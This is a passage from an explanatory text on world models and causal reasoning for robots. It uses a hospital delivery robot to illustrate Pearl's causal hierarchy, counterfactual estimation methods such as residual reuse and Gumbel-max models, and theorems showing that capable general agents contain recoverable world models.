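where the sum runs over all futures. The example also shows how little the forecast has to do with avoiding harm. On one trip in fifty, the robot predicts a slip and takes the ramp because the ramp is the action that goes with slipping.

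Real systems do not meet the ideal conditions of unlimited data, perfect learning, the same inputs for both methods and a robot that samples futures in proportion to their probability. A world-action model can also learn from ordinary video, which may make it much better than a direct copy when demonstrations are scarce. A model that always picks the most likely future will always take the corridor, but without comparing it with the ramp.

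Such a forecast also cannot answer the nurse. Suppose half her questions are about the ramp and half are about the corridor. A predictor that ignores which route she asks about can at best mix the outcomes of the two: 8 minutes with probability 0.5, 3 minutes with probability 0.45 and 63 minutes with probability 0.05. It would give an average of 8.5 minutes for either route.

Yu measures this kind of error in terms of information. Even the best forecast that ignores the action falls short of correct forecasts for each action by the mutual information between action and outcome, which is how much the outcome reveals about the action. In the hospital example, this is 1 bit, because the travel time always reveals which of two equally likely routes the robot took. The gap is zero only when all the actions lead to the same outcomes, in which case there is no need to compare them.

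The complete world-action model contains more than its forecast. An engineer can fix the action and work backwards with Bayes' rule:

p(slip | ramp) = p(slip) × p(ramp | slip) / p(ramp) = 0.02 × 1 / 0.2 = 0.1

This recovers the 10% chance of slipping from a robot that never uses it. The engineer could use the result to forecast delays on the ramp, or to turn the robot into a planner. The forecast's accuracy would depend on the demonstrations.

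### What demonstrations leave out

If the porters never take the ramp, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. Their logs would be the same whether the ramp was perfectly safe or made every robot slip, so no learning method can tell which is true from those logs alone, however large the network. Someone has to try the ramp, or know something about ramps from elsewhere.

Demonstrations can also mislead when the porters do use the ramp. Suppose they take it only when the floor feels dry, but the logs do not record this. Every ramp trip in the logs goes smoothly, so a model might predict that the ramp always takes 3 minutes. A planner using this model would send the robot up the ramp even when the floor is wet. The dryness of the floor affected both the porters' choice and the outcome, but the model predicts the outcome from the choice alone.

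Yu proves that either problem alone makes it impossible, in general, to learn the effects of actions. More ramp trips by the same porters would not solve the second problem, because those trips would all be on dry days. The hospital would have to record what the porters noticed, or have the robot try the ramp on days the porters did not choose.

Yu uses an example with two actions to measure how much the missing information matters. The demonstrator always takes the same action, which earns ½. The other action earns 1 in one possible world and 0 in a second. A learner that tries the other action with probability p earns (1 − p)/2 less than the best choice in the first world and p/2 less in the second. Choosing by coin toss gives the smallest worst-case loss, which is ¼ in either world. A robot that copies the demonstrator loses ½ in the first world.

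If the robot tried the other action once, it would learn which world it is in and could then choose perfectly. On a real ramp, one trial isn't enough, because a smooth trip is likely whether the chance of slipping is 5% or 10%. To distinguish a 10% chance from the threshold of one in twelve (about 8.3%) with reasonable confidence, the robot would need roughly a thousand trips or more.

### When the comparison goes wrong

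A planner can faithfully explain a bad choice. If its model puts the chance of a slip at 5% when the true figure is 10%, it predicts that the ramp will take 3 + 60 × 0.05 = 6 minutes and chooses it. The robot can truthfully report that it avoided the corridor because the ramp looked two minutes faster. This explanation helps an engineer find the fault because it contains the wrong number.

Winfield saw a mild case of misprediction when two robots with consequence engines approached each other. Each engine modelled the other robot as carrying straight on. In four of five runs they passed without trouble. In the fifth, both turned into each other's path at the same moment and had to shuffle about like two people on a pavement. Either robot could have explained its turn by citing the collision it had predicted, but the prediction was false because it left out the other robot's planning.

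Two forecasts can also differ for reasons unrelated to the action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that a model may change hidden background factors, such as friction, when it simulates a different grasp. If the hospital's planner assumed a wet floor on the ramp and a dry one in the corridor, part of the difference between its forecasts would come from the assumed weather rather than the choice of route.

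A planner with a perfect model can still choose badly if the best action is not among its candidates. Winfield's first robots tested every point on their grid, but a later version on humanoid robots tested only a sample of the options, according to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018). If the hospital has a lift that takes two minutes and the planner does not list it, the robot will choose the corridor. The robot could correctly tell the nurse that the ramp averages 9 minutes and the corridor takes 8, but the nurse would not learn from this answer that the robot had missed a much faster route.

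A model can also blur together the futures of different actions, a subtler fault that Zhou and Zhang (2026) call counterfactual collapse in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*. Suppose the robot is at a junction between two corridors that look the same, but only one leads to the ward. A model trained to predict camera images can predict them well while storing almost the same internal description of both corridors. Its predicted images would look right, but the planner would have little basis for choosing between the corridors.

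To measure the problem, Zhou and Zhang compare pairs of imagined futures and score the chance that two futures with different outcomes lie further apart inside the model than two with the same outcome. A score of 1 means the model separates them perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. They also train their own model to push futures with different outcomes apart and pull those with the same outcome together. The hardest and most useful training examples are futures that look alike but end differently.

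They tested it in a maze with repeated wall textures and on a task in which a robot arm pushes an object that may be hidden from view:

| | Separation, pushing | Success, pushing | Separation, maze | Success, maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier type of model | 0.71 | 65.1% | 0.70 | 67.3% |
| New model | 0.84 | 74.6% | 0.86 | 78.9% |

In a third task, set in a kitchen, early actions determined whether later ones would be possible. Planners sometimes failed because they chose a plan with a high predicted value that turned out badly. Such cases made up 18.4% of failures with the best earlier type of model and 9.7% with the new one. Planners are prone to this error because they search for the highest predicted value, which can be high because the model is wrong.

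The comparison somewhat favours the new model because only the new model received labels for the true outcomes during training, including things the robot could not see. Part of the improvement may come from this extra information. Among the five earlier types of model, those that separated futures better also planned better, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.95, but five is a small sample.

An engineer could run the same check on the hospital robot's model before using it to answer questions about the ramp. A model that didn't distinguish between the two routes would give the nurse nearly the same forecast for both, however realistic its pictures were. The check needs labelled outcomes. A simulator can supply these automatically, but in a real hospital somebody would have to record where the robot ended up and whether it slipped on each route.

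## Working out what would have happened on one past occasion

Suppose the hospital robot had a weak battery this morning, which adds 2 minutes to any trip, so the corridor took 10 minutes instead of 8. If the nurse asks how long the ramp would have taken today, the planner can only give its 9-minute average, which doesn't include the battery delay.

People mostly ask what would have happened on a past occasion after something has gone wrong. In a civil court, for example, a defendant may be liable for an injury if it probably would not have happened without the defendant's actions.

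### Three levels of causal question

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels:

| Level | Question about the ramp |
|---|---|
| Association | On trips that used the ramp, how long did the delivery take? |
| Intervention | If someone sends the robot up the ramp, how long will the delivery take? |
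| Counterfactual | The robot took the corridor and needed 10 minutes. How long would the ramp have taken? |

Pearl writes the second kind of question as P(y | do(x)), where do(x) means that someone sets the action to x from outside. He writes the third as P(yₓ | x′, y′), the chance that x would have led to y, given that x′ actually happened and led to y′. Answering a question at any level requires information from that level or a higher one.

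Questions at the three levels can have very different answers. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with an invented population of patients. Of those who took a drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But doctors mostly gave the drug to people with a natural resistance to the disease. If everyone took it, only 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. At the third level, the drug would have saved about 2% of the untreated patients who died, and would have killed about 89% of the untreated patients who lived.

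No trial could measure those last two figures, because nobody can both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated. Bareinboim and colleagues could calculate them because they had written the equations for the population themselves.

Pearl says AI planners gain knowledge of the second level by trying out their actions. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning at that level too. They also prove that second-level knowledge is almost never enough to answer every question at the third level. If someone drew a causal model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of drawing one for which it is enough would be zero.

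The exceptions include cases where chance plays no part. If the robot took the ramp one day, and the corridor always takes exactly 8 minutes, an engineer can say that the corridor would have taken 8 minutes that day.

Researchers who build world models often use "counterfactual" more loosely. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system that simulates "counterfactual futures" before it commits to a course. These simulations are second-level predictions of consequences, because no outcome has occurred yet for them to take into account.

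### Infer, change, predict

The standard way to answer a third-level question has three steps, known as abduction, action and prediction. For the hospital robot, they go like this:

1. Infer the hidden circumstances from what happened. The corridor took 10 minutes instead of 8, so the battery was weak.
2. Change the action from the corridor to the ramp, and leave the battery weak.
3. Predict again. The ramp would have taken 3 + 2 = 5 minutes without a slip, or 63 + 2 = 65 minutes with one.

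A planner already performs something like the last two steps. The first step makes the answer specific to this morning, but it is limited by the evidence, and a trip down the corridor provides none about the grip on the ramp. If the engineer has no other evidence, the best answer is 5 minutes with probability 0.9 and 65 minutes with probability 0.1.

Even those probabilities are based on the assumption that weak batteries and slippery ramps are unrelated. If cold weather causes both, a slow trip down the corridor is evidence of cold weather, and therefore of a higher chance of slipping on the ramp.

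Özçep's lecture slides, *Web-Mining Agents*, illustrate the same problem with a driver who takes Sepulveda road instead of the freeway and needs an hour. The freeway would also have been slow if traffic was heavy across the city, but it might have been clear if an accident blocked only Sepulveda. *What is a counterfactual?* describes the difficulty using a game of chance, where working out what another move would have led to requires knowing whether the die roll would have been the same.

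### Two hospitals with the same records

This example ignores slips and compares two imaginary hospitals. In both, half of all corridor trips take 8 minutes and half take 10, while half of all ramp trips take 3 minutes and half take 5. In the first hospital, a weak battery causes the delays, slowing the robot on either route. In the second, visitors cause them by crowding into the corridor on some mornings and onto the ramp on the others.

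This morning the corridor took 10 minutes. In the first hospital, the ramp would have taken 5 minutes, because the battery would have been just as weak. In the second, it would have taken 3 minutes, because the visitors were all in the corridor. Yet over many trips the two hospitals have the same travel times for each route, and they would still match however many times an engineer chose the route by coin toss. Each trip uses only one route, so no record shows how long both would have taken on the same morning.

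*Counterfactual World Models* makes the argument with a simpler example. U is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In two possible worlds, action a has the outcome U. The other action, a′, has the outcome U in the first world and 1 − U in the second. The statistics for each action are the same in both worlds. But if a has just produced 0.9, a′ would have produced 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second.

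The paper proves that this problem remains even for someone who knows the exact distribution of outcomes for every action. Without further assumptions, any method has a worst-case error that no amount of data can reduce to zero.

A more powerful world model does not solve this problem. Many generative models turn a hidden random number into a prediction, so an engineer could imitate the three steps above by finding the number that would have produced this morning's 10 minutes and reusing it for the ramp. But training does not ensure that the number represents the same circumstances on both routes. The model would fit the logs just as well if high numbers meant slow trips in the corridor and fast trips on the ramp.

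To get the missing information, the hospital could send two robots at the same moment by different routes. An engineer with a simulator can sometimes replay an episode with the same chance events, as ACTER does with car crashes. Otherwise, someone has to make an assumption about how the hidden circumstances affect each action.

### Adding the predicted difference

*Counterfactual World Models* proposes a very simple rule:

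outcome under a′ ≈ observed outcome + μ(a′) − μ(a)

Here μ(a) is the world model's average forecast for action a. The paper's main example is a boat in a hidden current. Suppose the boat ends up 3 metres south of where the model predicted. By this rule, it would also have ended up 3 metres south of the prediction for any other heading. The paper calls the rule residual reuse because it applies the same residual, the gap between forecast and outcome, to the other action. It needs two forecasts from an ordinary world model and no extra training. Control engineers have long used similar corrections.

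The rule is exact if switching actions changes the outcome by the same amount whatever the hidden circumstances. In the first of the two hospitals, the ramp is always 5 minutes faster. It takes 4 minutes on average and the alternative takes 9, so the rule correctly gives 10 + 4 − 9 = 5 minutes for the ramp. In the second hospital, the ramp is sometimes 3 minutes faster and sometimes 7. The rule still gives 5 minutes when the right answer is 3, so the ramp's average of 4 would have been closer.

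The following ratio shows how well the rule can do:

ρ = Var(Y(a′) − Y(a)) / Var(Y(a′))

Y(a) is the outcome of action a, and Var is the variance over the hidden circumstances. If the average forecasts are exact, the numerator is the rule's mean squared error and the denominator is that of the best forecast that ignores what happened. The rule does better than that forecast if ρ is below 1 and worse if ρ is above 1. In the first hospital ρ is 0, and in the second it is 4.

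Physics often keeps ρ small over short times. Suppose a boat starts in state s, and the action a and a hidden disturbance ε push on it separately for a time h. Then

new state = s + h v(s, a) + h w(s, ε) + R

where v is the effect of the action, w is the effect of the disturbance, and R is a remainder roughly proportional to h². Subtracting the new states for two actions removes w. The disturbance can therefore affect the difference only through R, for instance because another heading would have taken the boat to a place where the current is a little different.

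If the typical size of R is at most Ch², for some constant C, the rule's typical error is at most 2Ch². The disturbance moves the boat by an amount proportional to h, so the share of the variance that the rule leaves unexplained falls with h², and halving the time cuts that share to about a quarter. The paper also proves that, for very short times, no other method with the same information can guarantee a meaningfully smaller error.

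How short is short enough depends on the system. Ordinary logs are not enough to work it out, because they do not determine ρ. If the logs show that outcomes vary much more under one action than under another, that is a warning sign, but it would not appear in the second hospital's logs, because outcomes vary equally on its two routes.

The derivation also rules out several common situations:

- A worn motor may deliver only a fraction of the power that the controller commands. The loss then depends on the command, so it does not act as a separate force.
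- The disturbance may decide whether the robot hits something, which changes its motion abruptly.
- The measurements may be unsuitable. The rule works on the boat's position, but on raw images it leaves a dark imprint and a blurred copy of the boat.
- The forecasts may not reflect what the actions cause, as with the porters who used the ramp only when the floor felt dry.

### Tests in simulation

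The researchers tested the rule in simulators that could replay a moment with the same hidden disturbance but a different action. The disturbances included faults such as a constant offset in a motor's target position. The world models learned from camera images of ordinary episodes, with one action at each moment, and never from replays.

The researchers measured how much of the variance in the true alternative outcomes each method explained. A score of 100% is perfect, and 0% is no better than always guessing the average. Four of the systems were a robot hand, a ball-and-cup toy, a robot arm and a task that involves carrying liquid:

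| Method | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Copying the observed outcome | 7–44% |
| World model alone | 38–46% |
| True simulator, averaged over disturbances | 49–51% |
| World model with the rule | 86–96% |

A perfect simulator that ignored the observed outcome did much worse than an imperfect model that used it. The rule's scores fell to 6% or less when it was given outcomes from the wrong events, so the improvement depended on what had happened in each event. On an underwater vehicle, the rule explained about 71% to 76% of the variance with the same amount of data, and 90% to 94% with 16 times as much. Much of the remaining error on the vehicle came from the world model rather than the rule.

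The researchers also tested hindsight planning, which means finding an action that would have reached a goal in an event that had just occurred. With the rule, the planner found such an action in 35% to 69% of events. The same world model without the rule found one in 9% to 25%, and a planner with the true simulator but no observed outcome found one in 14% to 23%. Two more attempts at the same event raised the success rate with the rule to between 51% and 97%.

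The correction helped with later actions only if the fault was still there. Over three steps with a lasting fault, it raised success from 4–25% to 11–51%. It made little difference when each step had a new disturbance. With no disturbance, it lowered success by 4 to 15 percentage points.

Performance also depended on how much the disturbance varied between the places the actions led to. For the boat, ρ was almost zero when the eddies in the current were 1,000 boat lengths across, and rose to 0.49 when they were 1.25 boat lengths across. How quickly the current changed over time hardly mattered, because the boat would have met the same changes on every heading.

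The rule failed under the conditions predicted by the theory. When a fault in the robot hand scaled entirely with the command, ρ was about 2, and the rule explained at best 11% of the variance, compared with 41% or 42% for the world model alone. In another task, a disturbance could determine whether a pusher touched a block. Even with exact average forecasts, the rule scored 6%, −16% and −44% on three measures of the block's velocity, while forecasts that did not use the outcome scored 20% to 39%.

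All this evidence comes from simulations, and the rule corrects one short movement at a time, while a trip across a hospital lasts much longer.

### The rule at the hospital

Now put the slips back. The corridor took 10 minutes this morning, and the average forecasts are 9 minutes for the ramp and 8 for the corridor. The rule gives

10 + 9 − 8 = 11 minutes

for the ramp, but the true answer is either 5 or 65. The rule handles the battery correctly, because a weak battery adds 2 minutes on either route. It cannot handle the slip, a separate hidden event that a trip down the corridor does not reveal. The 11 minutes are the average of the two possible answers, 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 65, and no trip up the ramp would ever take that long or that little.

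As a forecast, 11 minutes is barely more accurate than one that ignores this morning's trip. Suppose the battery is weak on half of all mornings. The slips then contribute 0.1 × 0.9 × 60² = 324 to the variance of the ramp's travel time, and the battery contributes 1. So ρ = 324/325, and the rule removes about 0.3% of the squared error.

The rule does much worse on the opposite question. Suppose the robot had a good battery, took the ramp, slipped and arrived after 63 minutes, and the nurse asks how long the corridor would have taken. The rule gives 63 + 8 − 9 = 62 minutes, but the right answer is 8, the same as the ordinary forecast. The rule carries over the whole delay, even though the robot would not have been on the ramp where it slipped. A similar problem arises with the pusher and the block, where a hidden disturbance may cause an abrupt event under one action but not another.

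The battery may also be less simple than it looks. A real battery would probably slow the robot by a percentage. If every trip took 25% longer, the corridor would still take 10 minutes, but a smooth trip up the ramp would take 3.75 minutes instead of 5. The battery would then be the same kind of fault as the worn motor.

An engineer could give the nurse a better answer by treating the two problems separately. The corridor trip shows how weak the battery was, and other evidence might show whether the ramp was slippery. If another robot climbed it at about the same time without slipping, or a sensor recorded a dry floor, the answer is much more likely to be 5 minutes.

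### Assuming how chance carries over

Adding a residual makes little sense when the outcome is a category, such as slipping or not slipping. Suppose the hospital has a second ramp with a rubber mat, where the robot slips on 5% of trips, compared with 10% on the first. The robot has just slipped on the first ramp. Would it have slipped if it had taken the second instead?

The two percentages are consistent with any answer from 0% to 50%. If the mat fails only on days when the first ramp is slippery, half of the slips on the first ramp would also have happened on the second. If it fails only on other days, none would have. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) is about calculating ranges like this when the data do not determine an exact answer.

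Getting a single figure requires an assumption. A common one in epidemiology is monotonicity, the assumption that if an action makes a bad outcome less likely overall, it never causes that outcome in a case where the alternative would have avoided it. Under monotonicity, the answer is 50%. If slips on the two ramps are independent, it is 5%. No number of trips up one ramp at a time would show which assumption is right.

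Monotonicity applies to outcomes with two possible values. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, extend the idea to more. They start with an example that has four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability under the action taken | Probability under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
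| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Outcome 2 occurred. Two mechanisms can fit these probabilities perfectly, yet one implies that the alternative action would have led to outcome 3 and the other implies outcome 4. Outcome 3 seems wrong, because the alternative makes it less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called counterfactual stability. The result can switch to another outcome only if the alternative multiplies that outcome's probability by a larger factor than it multiplies the probability of the outcome that occurred. This allows outcome 4, whose probability rises by a factor of 2.5, and rules out outcome 3.

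Oberst and Sontag's Gumbel-max model satisfies the condition. It gives each outcome a score, which is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number from the Gumbel distribution, and the outcome with the highest score occurs. To answer a question about the past, the program draws random numbers that would have produced the observed outcome. It keeps those numbers, substitutes the probabilities for the other action and finds the new highest score. Oberst and Sontag say that no data could confirm this mechanism over others that fit the same probabilities.

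They demonstrated it on 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis. The patients' treatment had followed a near-optimal policy, and a program learned a new policy from the records, which left out blood glucose and diabetes. Standard evaluation methods rated the new policy as better, although it was much worse. The counterfactuals were just as optimistic overall, but an expert could use them to choose which patients to check. In about 10% of the records, the patient had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

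The method's false answer about a particular patient therefore helped to expose a bad world model. A nurse given such an answer as an explanation could not tell that it was false unless she could check it against something the model had left out.

*Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) presents counterfactually guided policy search, a method that uses past episodes to train a policy and relies on knowing the rules of the environment. The method infers the hidden circumstances of an episode, called the scenario, and then simulates what other actions would have led to in the same scenario.

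The test used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, with most of the board hidden at every step. A neural network inferred the starting layout from the record of a whole game. Once the layout is fixed, each move has only one possible result, so there was no other randomness to carry over into the simulation. Simulations from inferred layouts accurately predicted how well a policy would do. Policies trained on them also performed better than policies trained on simulations from layouts generated by a model, many of which had no solution.

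Buesing and colleagues gave the program the true rules of the game and gave the network the true layouts during training. They think their most restrictive requirement is probably that the scenario be inferred accurately, since a wrong inference could make bad luck look like the result of the agent's action and make the alternatives look too good. At the hospital, an engineer who blamed this morning's 2-minute delay on the corridor instead of the battery would tell the nurse that a smooth trip up the ramp would have taken 3 minutes, when it would have taken 5.

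## When a policy must contain a model of consequences

A robot with one job can do it without predicting what will happen on the ramp. Suppose the hospital replaces its delivery robot with one that carries out thousands of different instructions about as well as any robot could. The new robot may still be reactive, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that a policy that does well enough on goals with many steps determines an approximate world model. An engineer could work out from the robot's choices alone how likely it is to slip on the ramp, whatever its design or training.

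The strongest theoretical challenge to a sharp distinction between reacting and planning comes from Richens and colleagues. Contrary to Brooks, they conclude that a generally capable agent has to learn how its world works, even if nobody builds a component for that purpose.

### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem is about policies that take a goal and the history so far as inputs. A simple goal, such as "eventually be at the ward", specifies some target situations or actions and a time, which can be now, the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of simple goals to achieve in order, and its depth is the length of the list. "Eventually reach the pharmacy, then the ward, then the charger" has depth 3. A composite goal joins sequential goals with "or", and its depth is that of the longest one. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by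 step or find an engineer and report the fault.

The failure rate δ compares the robot with the best possible policy. For every goal up to depth n, the robot must satisfy

P(robot achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best policy achieves the goal)

If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.25 has to achieve it at least 60% of the time. A robot with a failure rate of zero can still fail often if the goal is hard.

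The proof also assumes that the world has a finite number of situations and fixed probabilities, that the robot sees its situation completely, and that it can get from any situation to any other. A robot that slips must therefore be able to return to the foot of the ramp. This last assumption excludes actions with irreversible bad effects, where Kirsh argued that looking ahead matters.

### Reading the slip chance from the robot's choices

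To find out how likely the robot is to slip on the ramp, the engineer offers it a choice between two incompatible goals:

1. The engineer picks a number of tries, such as 25, and a number k, starting at 0.
2. The robot receives this goal: either turn left now, then take the ramp 25 times and slip at most k times, or turn right now, then take the ramp 25 times and slip more than k times.
3. The engineer notes which way the policy would turn first. This turn commits the robot to one half of the goal.
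4. The engineer raises k by one and asks again, until the answer changes from right to left.
5. The value of k at the change, divided by 25, is the estimated chance of slipping.

With a true slip chance of 10%, the two halves have these chances of success:

| k | Slip at most k times | Slip more than k times | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 93% | Right |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | Right |
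| 2 | 54% | 46% | Left |
| 3 | 76% | 24% | Left |

A robot with a failure rate of zero changes its answer at k = 2, so the estimate is 2/25, or 8%. The engineer needs to see only the robot's first turn each time, so the robot never has to climb the ramp. Repeating the procedure for every situation, action and outcome gives a complete world model.

A less capable robot may change its answer at a slightly different point. With a failure rate of 0.25, it may turn either way at k = 2, because 46% is more than three quarters of 54%. At k = 1 and k = 3, the two percentages are too far apart for the robot to turn either way. It therefore changes its answer at k = 2 or k = 3, which gives an estimate of 8% or 12%.

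### How accurate the estimate is

If p is the true probability and n the greatest depth the robot can handle, the error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each try adds two simple goals, one for taking the ramp and one for the outcome. The first turn adds one more, so 25 tries give a depth of 51. For a 10% slip chance and a failure rate of zero, the greatest possible error at that depth is √(0.18/50) = 0.06, so the estimate must lie between 4% and 16%. At depth 2, the greatest possible error is √0.18, or about 0.42, so the estimate could be anything from 0% to 52%.

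A robot that often fails can still reveal a good model if it can handle long enough goals. With a failure rate of 0.9, the bound is again 0.06 for goals of depth 501.

An error of 0.06 is too large for the nurse's question. If the engineer uses the extracted model's estimate of 8%, the ramp averages 3 + 60 × 0.08 = 7.8 minutes, which is faster than the corridor, so the robot would seem to have been wrong to avoid the ramp. The formula requires 324 tries, or depth 649, to guarantee an estimate on the right side of one in twelve. About 60 tries would be enough for a robot with a failure rate of zero, because its switching point is always within one slip of the average number.

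Rare events are harder still. If the robot slipped once in a thousand climbs, the error at depth 51 could be six times the probability of a slip. Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent, or one that handles only short goals, may not need to learn unlikely transitions at all. But these transitions include the accidents that someone might most want to ask about.

### Goals that end at the next step

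Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals concern only the next step can be perfect at every one of these goals, even though its policy puts no limits on what any transition probability could be.

The proof uses a world in which every action has the same effects, so every policy is optimal, whether the chance of slipping is 0 or 1. An engineer who sees only the robot's choices cannot rule out that world.

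An engineer usually knows that the ramp and the corridor differ, but this is not always enough to recover the slip probabilities from the robot's choices. A robot told to avoid slipping at the next step would choose the corridor whether the ramp's slip chance was 1% or 99%, so its choices show only which action is safer. Many reactive skills, including steering around a trolley, are like this, so the main theorem does not show that they contain a hidden world model.

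### Testing the extraction

In their experiment, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 situations and five actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. Agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. The researchers then ran a simpler version of the procedure on each agent and compared the extracted probabilities with the true ones:

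| Steps of experience | Average error, depth 10 | Average error, depth 50 | Average error, depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

These agents badly violated the theorem's assumptions. At every depth and level of experience, they failed completely at some goals, and with a failure rate of 1 the theorem guarantees nothing. The extraction still worked because the agents did well on average.

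The experiment is weaker evidence about reactive machines, because every agent had an explicit world model and planned with it. The extraction procedure had no access to that model, so the test shows that an outsider can recover a model from behaviour, but not that an agent trained without one would acquire it. Making the goals longer also stopped helping past a certain length, probably because the remaining error was in the agents' own models.

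Suppose a planning robot wrongly believes that the ramp's slip chance is 5% and chooses its goals accordingly. It would change its answer at k = 1, and the engineer would get an estimate of 4%. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers an agent's own model, accurate or not, if the agent's choices are nearly the best according to that model. But this version assumes that the agent has a model.

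### Robots that fail, or choose at random

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gives a proof for agents that do well only on average, including agents that choose partly at random. One part of the average error shrinks as the number of tries grows, and the other depends on the average failure rate. More tries do not remove the second part, so an agent that fails at 4% of what it could achieve may leave an error of about four percentage points however long the goals are.

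Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, keeps the requirement that the agent do well on every goal but allows it to randomise. The engineer must then measure how often the robot turns each way and look for the point where left becomes more likely. The failure rate must be below one half, because a robot that always tossed a coin would have a failure rate of at most one half on these goals, and the engineer would learn nothing from its turns. The bound is also looser. For the ramp, with 25 tries and a failure rate of zero, it is about 0.13 instead of 0.06.

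Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. Writing out "slip at most twice in 25 tries" as sequential goals takes 326 versions, one for each possible order of slips and smooth climbs. Cifuentes uses goals with only two versions, such as "either slip on the first try, or climb smoothly s times in a row". Richens and colleagues had used similar goals in their experiment, and Cifuentes proved how fast the error shrinks.

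These simpler goals work very well for the ramp. The chance of one slip is 10%, while the chance of 21 smooth climbs in a row is 10.9%, and of 22 it is 9.8%. A robot with a failure rate of zero therefore chooses the smooth climbs up to s = 21 and the slip from s = 22. This switch happens at s = 22 only if the slip chance is between about 9.9% and 10.3%, so the engineer can tell the nurse that the ramp averages about 9 minutes. The longest goal in this test has depth 45.

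### Robots that cannot see everything

Cifuentes extends the theorem to robots with incomplete information, and the proof covers even a robot that sees nothing. Because the goals have no deadline, a blind robot can wander at random until it takes the ramp, and keep wandering until it has done so 25 times. Only the first turn requires any knowledge, and the correct choice depends on the chance of slipping.

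Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd. The goals refer to the robot's true situation, so the robot could achieve a goal without detecting that it had. If the goals referred only to what the robot observes, a blind robot could achieve all of them perfectly without any information about the ramp.

Nayebi uses goals about observations, in which the robot bets on what it will observe after a fixed series of actions, such as whether its tilt sensor will register a slip. A simple bet doesn't reveal the robot's estimate of the chance of a slip, because "no slip" is the best bet whether that chance is 10% or 40%. The engineer therefore lets the robot choose between betting on a slip and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the robot prefers the lottery when its chance of winning is 11% but bets on the slip when it is 9%, the robot's estimate of the chance of a slip is around 10%.

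Nayebi also proves that, to perform well, such a robot needs a memory that distinguishes between situations that look the same, at least when the bets test the difference. Suppose two corridors look the same, but a slip is likely in one and unlikely in the other. A robot that stores the same internal state in both has to make the same bet in both, so it will often be wrong in one of them.

### Robots that adapt to changed surroundings

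In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved an earlier theorem about a different ability, that of making good decisions when something in the agent's surroundings changes and the agent knows what has changed. An agent that can do this for a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. To assess these patients well without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

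Adapting to new surroundings takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same surroundings. Suppose the air by the ramp is damp whenever the floor is wet. A robot can predict both after every action without knowing which causes the other. But if someone dries the air with a machine, the robot has to know whether that will dry the floor. Richens and colleagues use this kind of case to argue that the 2024 theorem requires strictly more knowledge than their own.

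However, the 2024 theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the surroundings, such as diagnosing a patient or judging whether the ramp is wet. It does not cover taking the ramp, which changes where the robot is and whether it slips. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such actions but did not prove it.

### Why one goal hides what many goals reveal

These theorems do not contradict the finding by Yau and colleagues that it is generally impossible to work back from action values to the outcomes behind them, because that finding concerns values for one fixed reward and the theorems require a policy that handles many goals.

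An engineer who knows the travel times can learn about the ramp by giving the delivery robot different goals and seeing which route it takes. When the robot takes the corridor, the engineer can infer that the slip chance is at least one in twelve. Suppose the robot also accepts an instruction to count each slip as a 20-minute delay instead of an hour. The ramp is then faster if the slip chance is below one in four, and the robot takes the ramp. The two choices show that the slip chance is between one in twelve and one in four, and further instructions would narrow the range.

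Similarly, the engineer's either-or goals immediately distinguish the slippery ramp from the steep one, although both score −9 for an ordinary delivery. The robot never slips on the steep ramp, so it turns left there even at k = 0.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure how little the best policy for a single reward reveals about the environment. Assuming that all possible environments are equally likely beforehand, they find that learning this policy provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information in an environment with n situations and m actions. With 20 situations and five actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full description of such an environment needs 1,900 separate probabilities.

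### What an engineer could do with the theorem

Few real robots accept the goals that the extraction needs, and Harwood and colleagues find those goals unnatural. For example, a hospital would have to train its robot to be as good at slipping more than twice in 25 climbs as it is at avoiding slips. If the robot accepts only the instruction "take this to the ward", the engineer cannot ask about anything else.

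It is also hard to check that the robot is capable enough, because the failure rate depends on the best possible success rate, which depends on the slip chance the engineer is trying to find. Near the switching point even a perfect robot succeeds only about half the time, so a robot that succeeds 54% of the time could be perfect or mediocre. The engineer could have the robot attempt the goals on the real ramp, but counting the slips would then be simpler.

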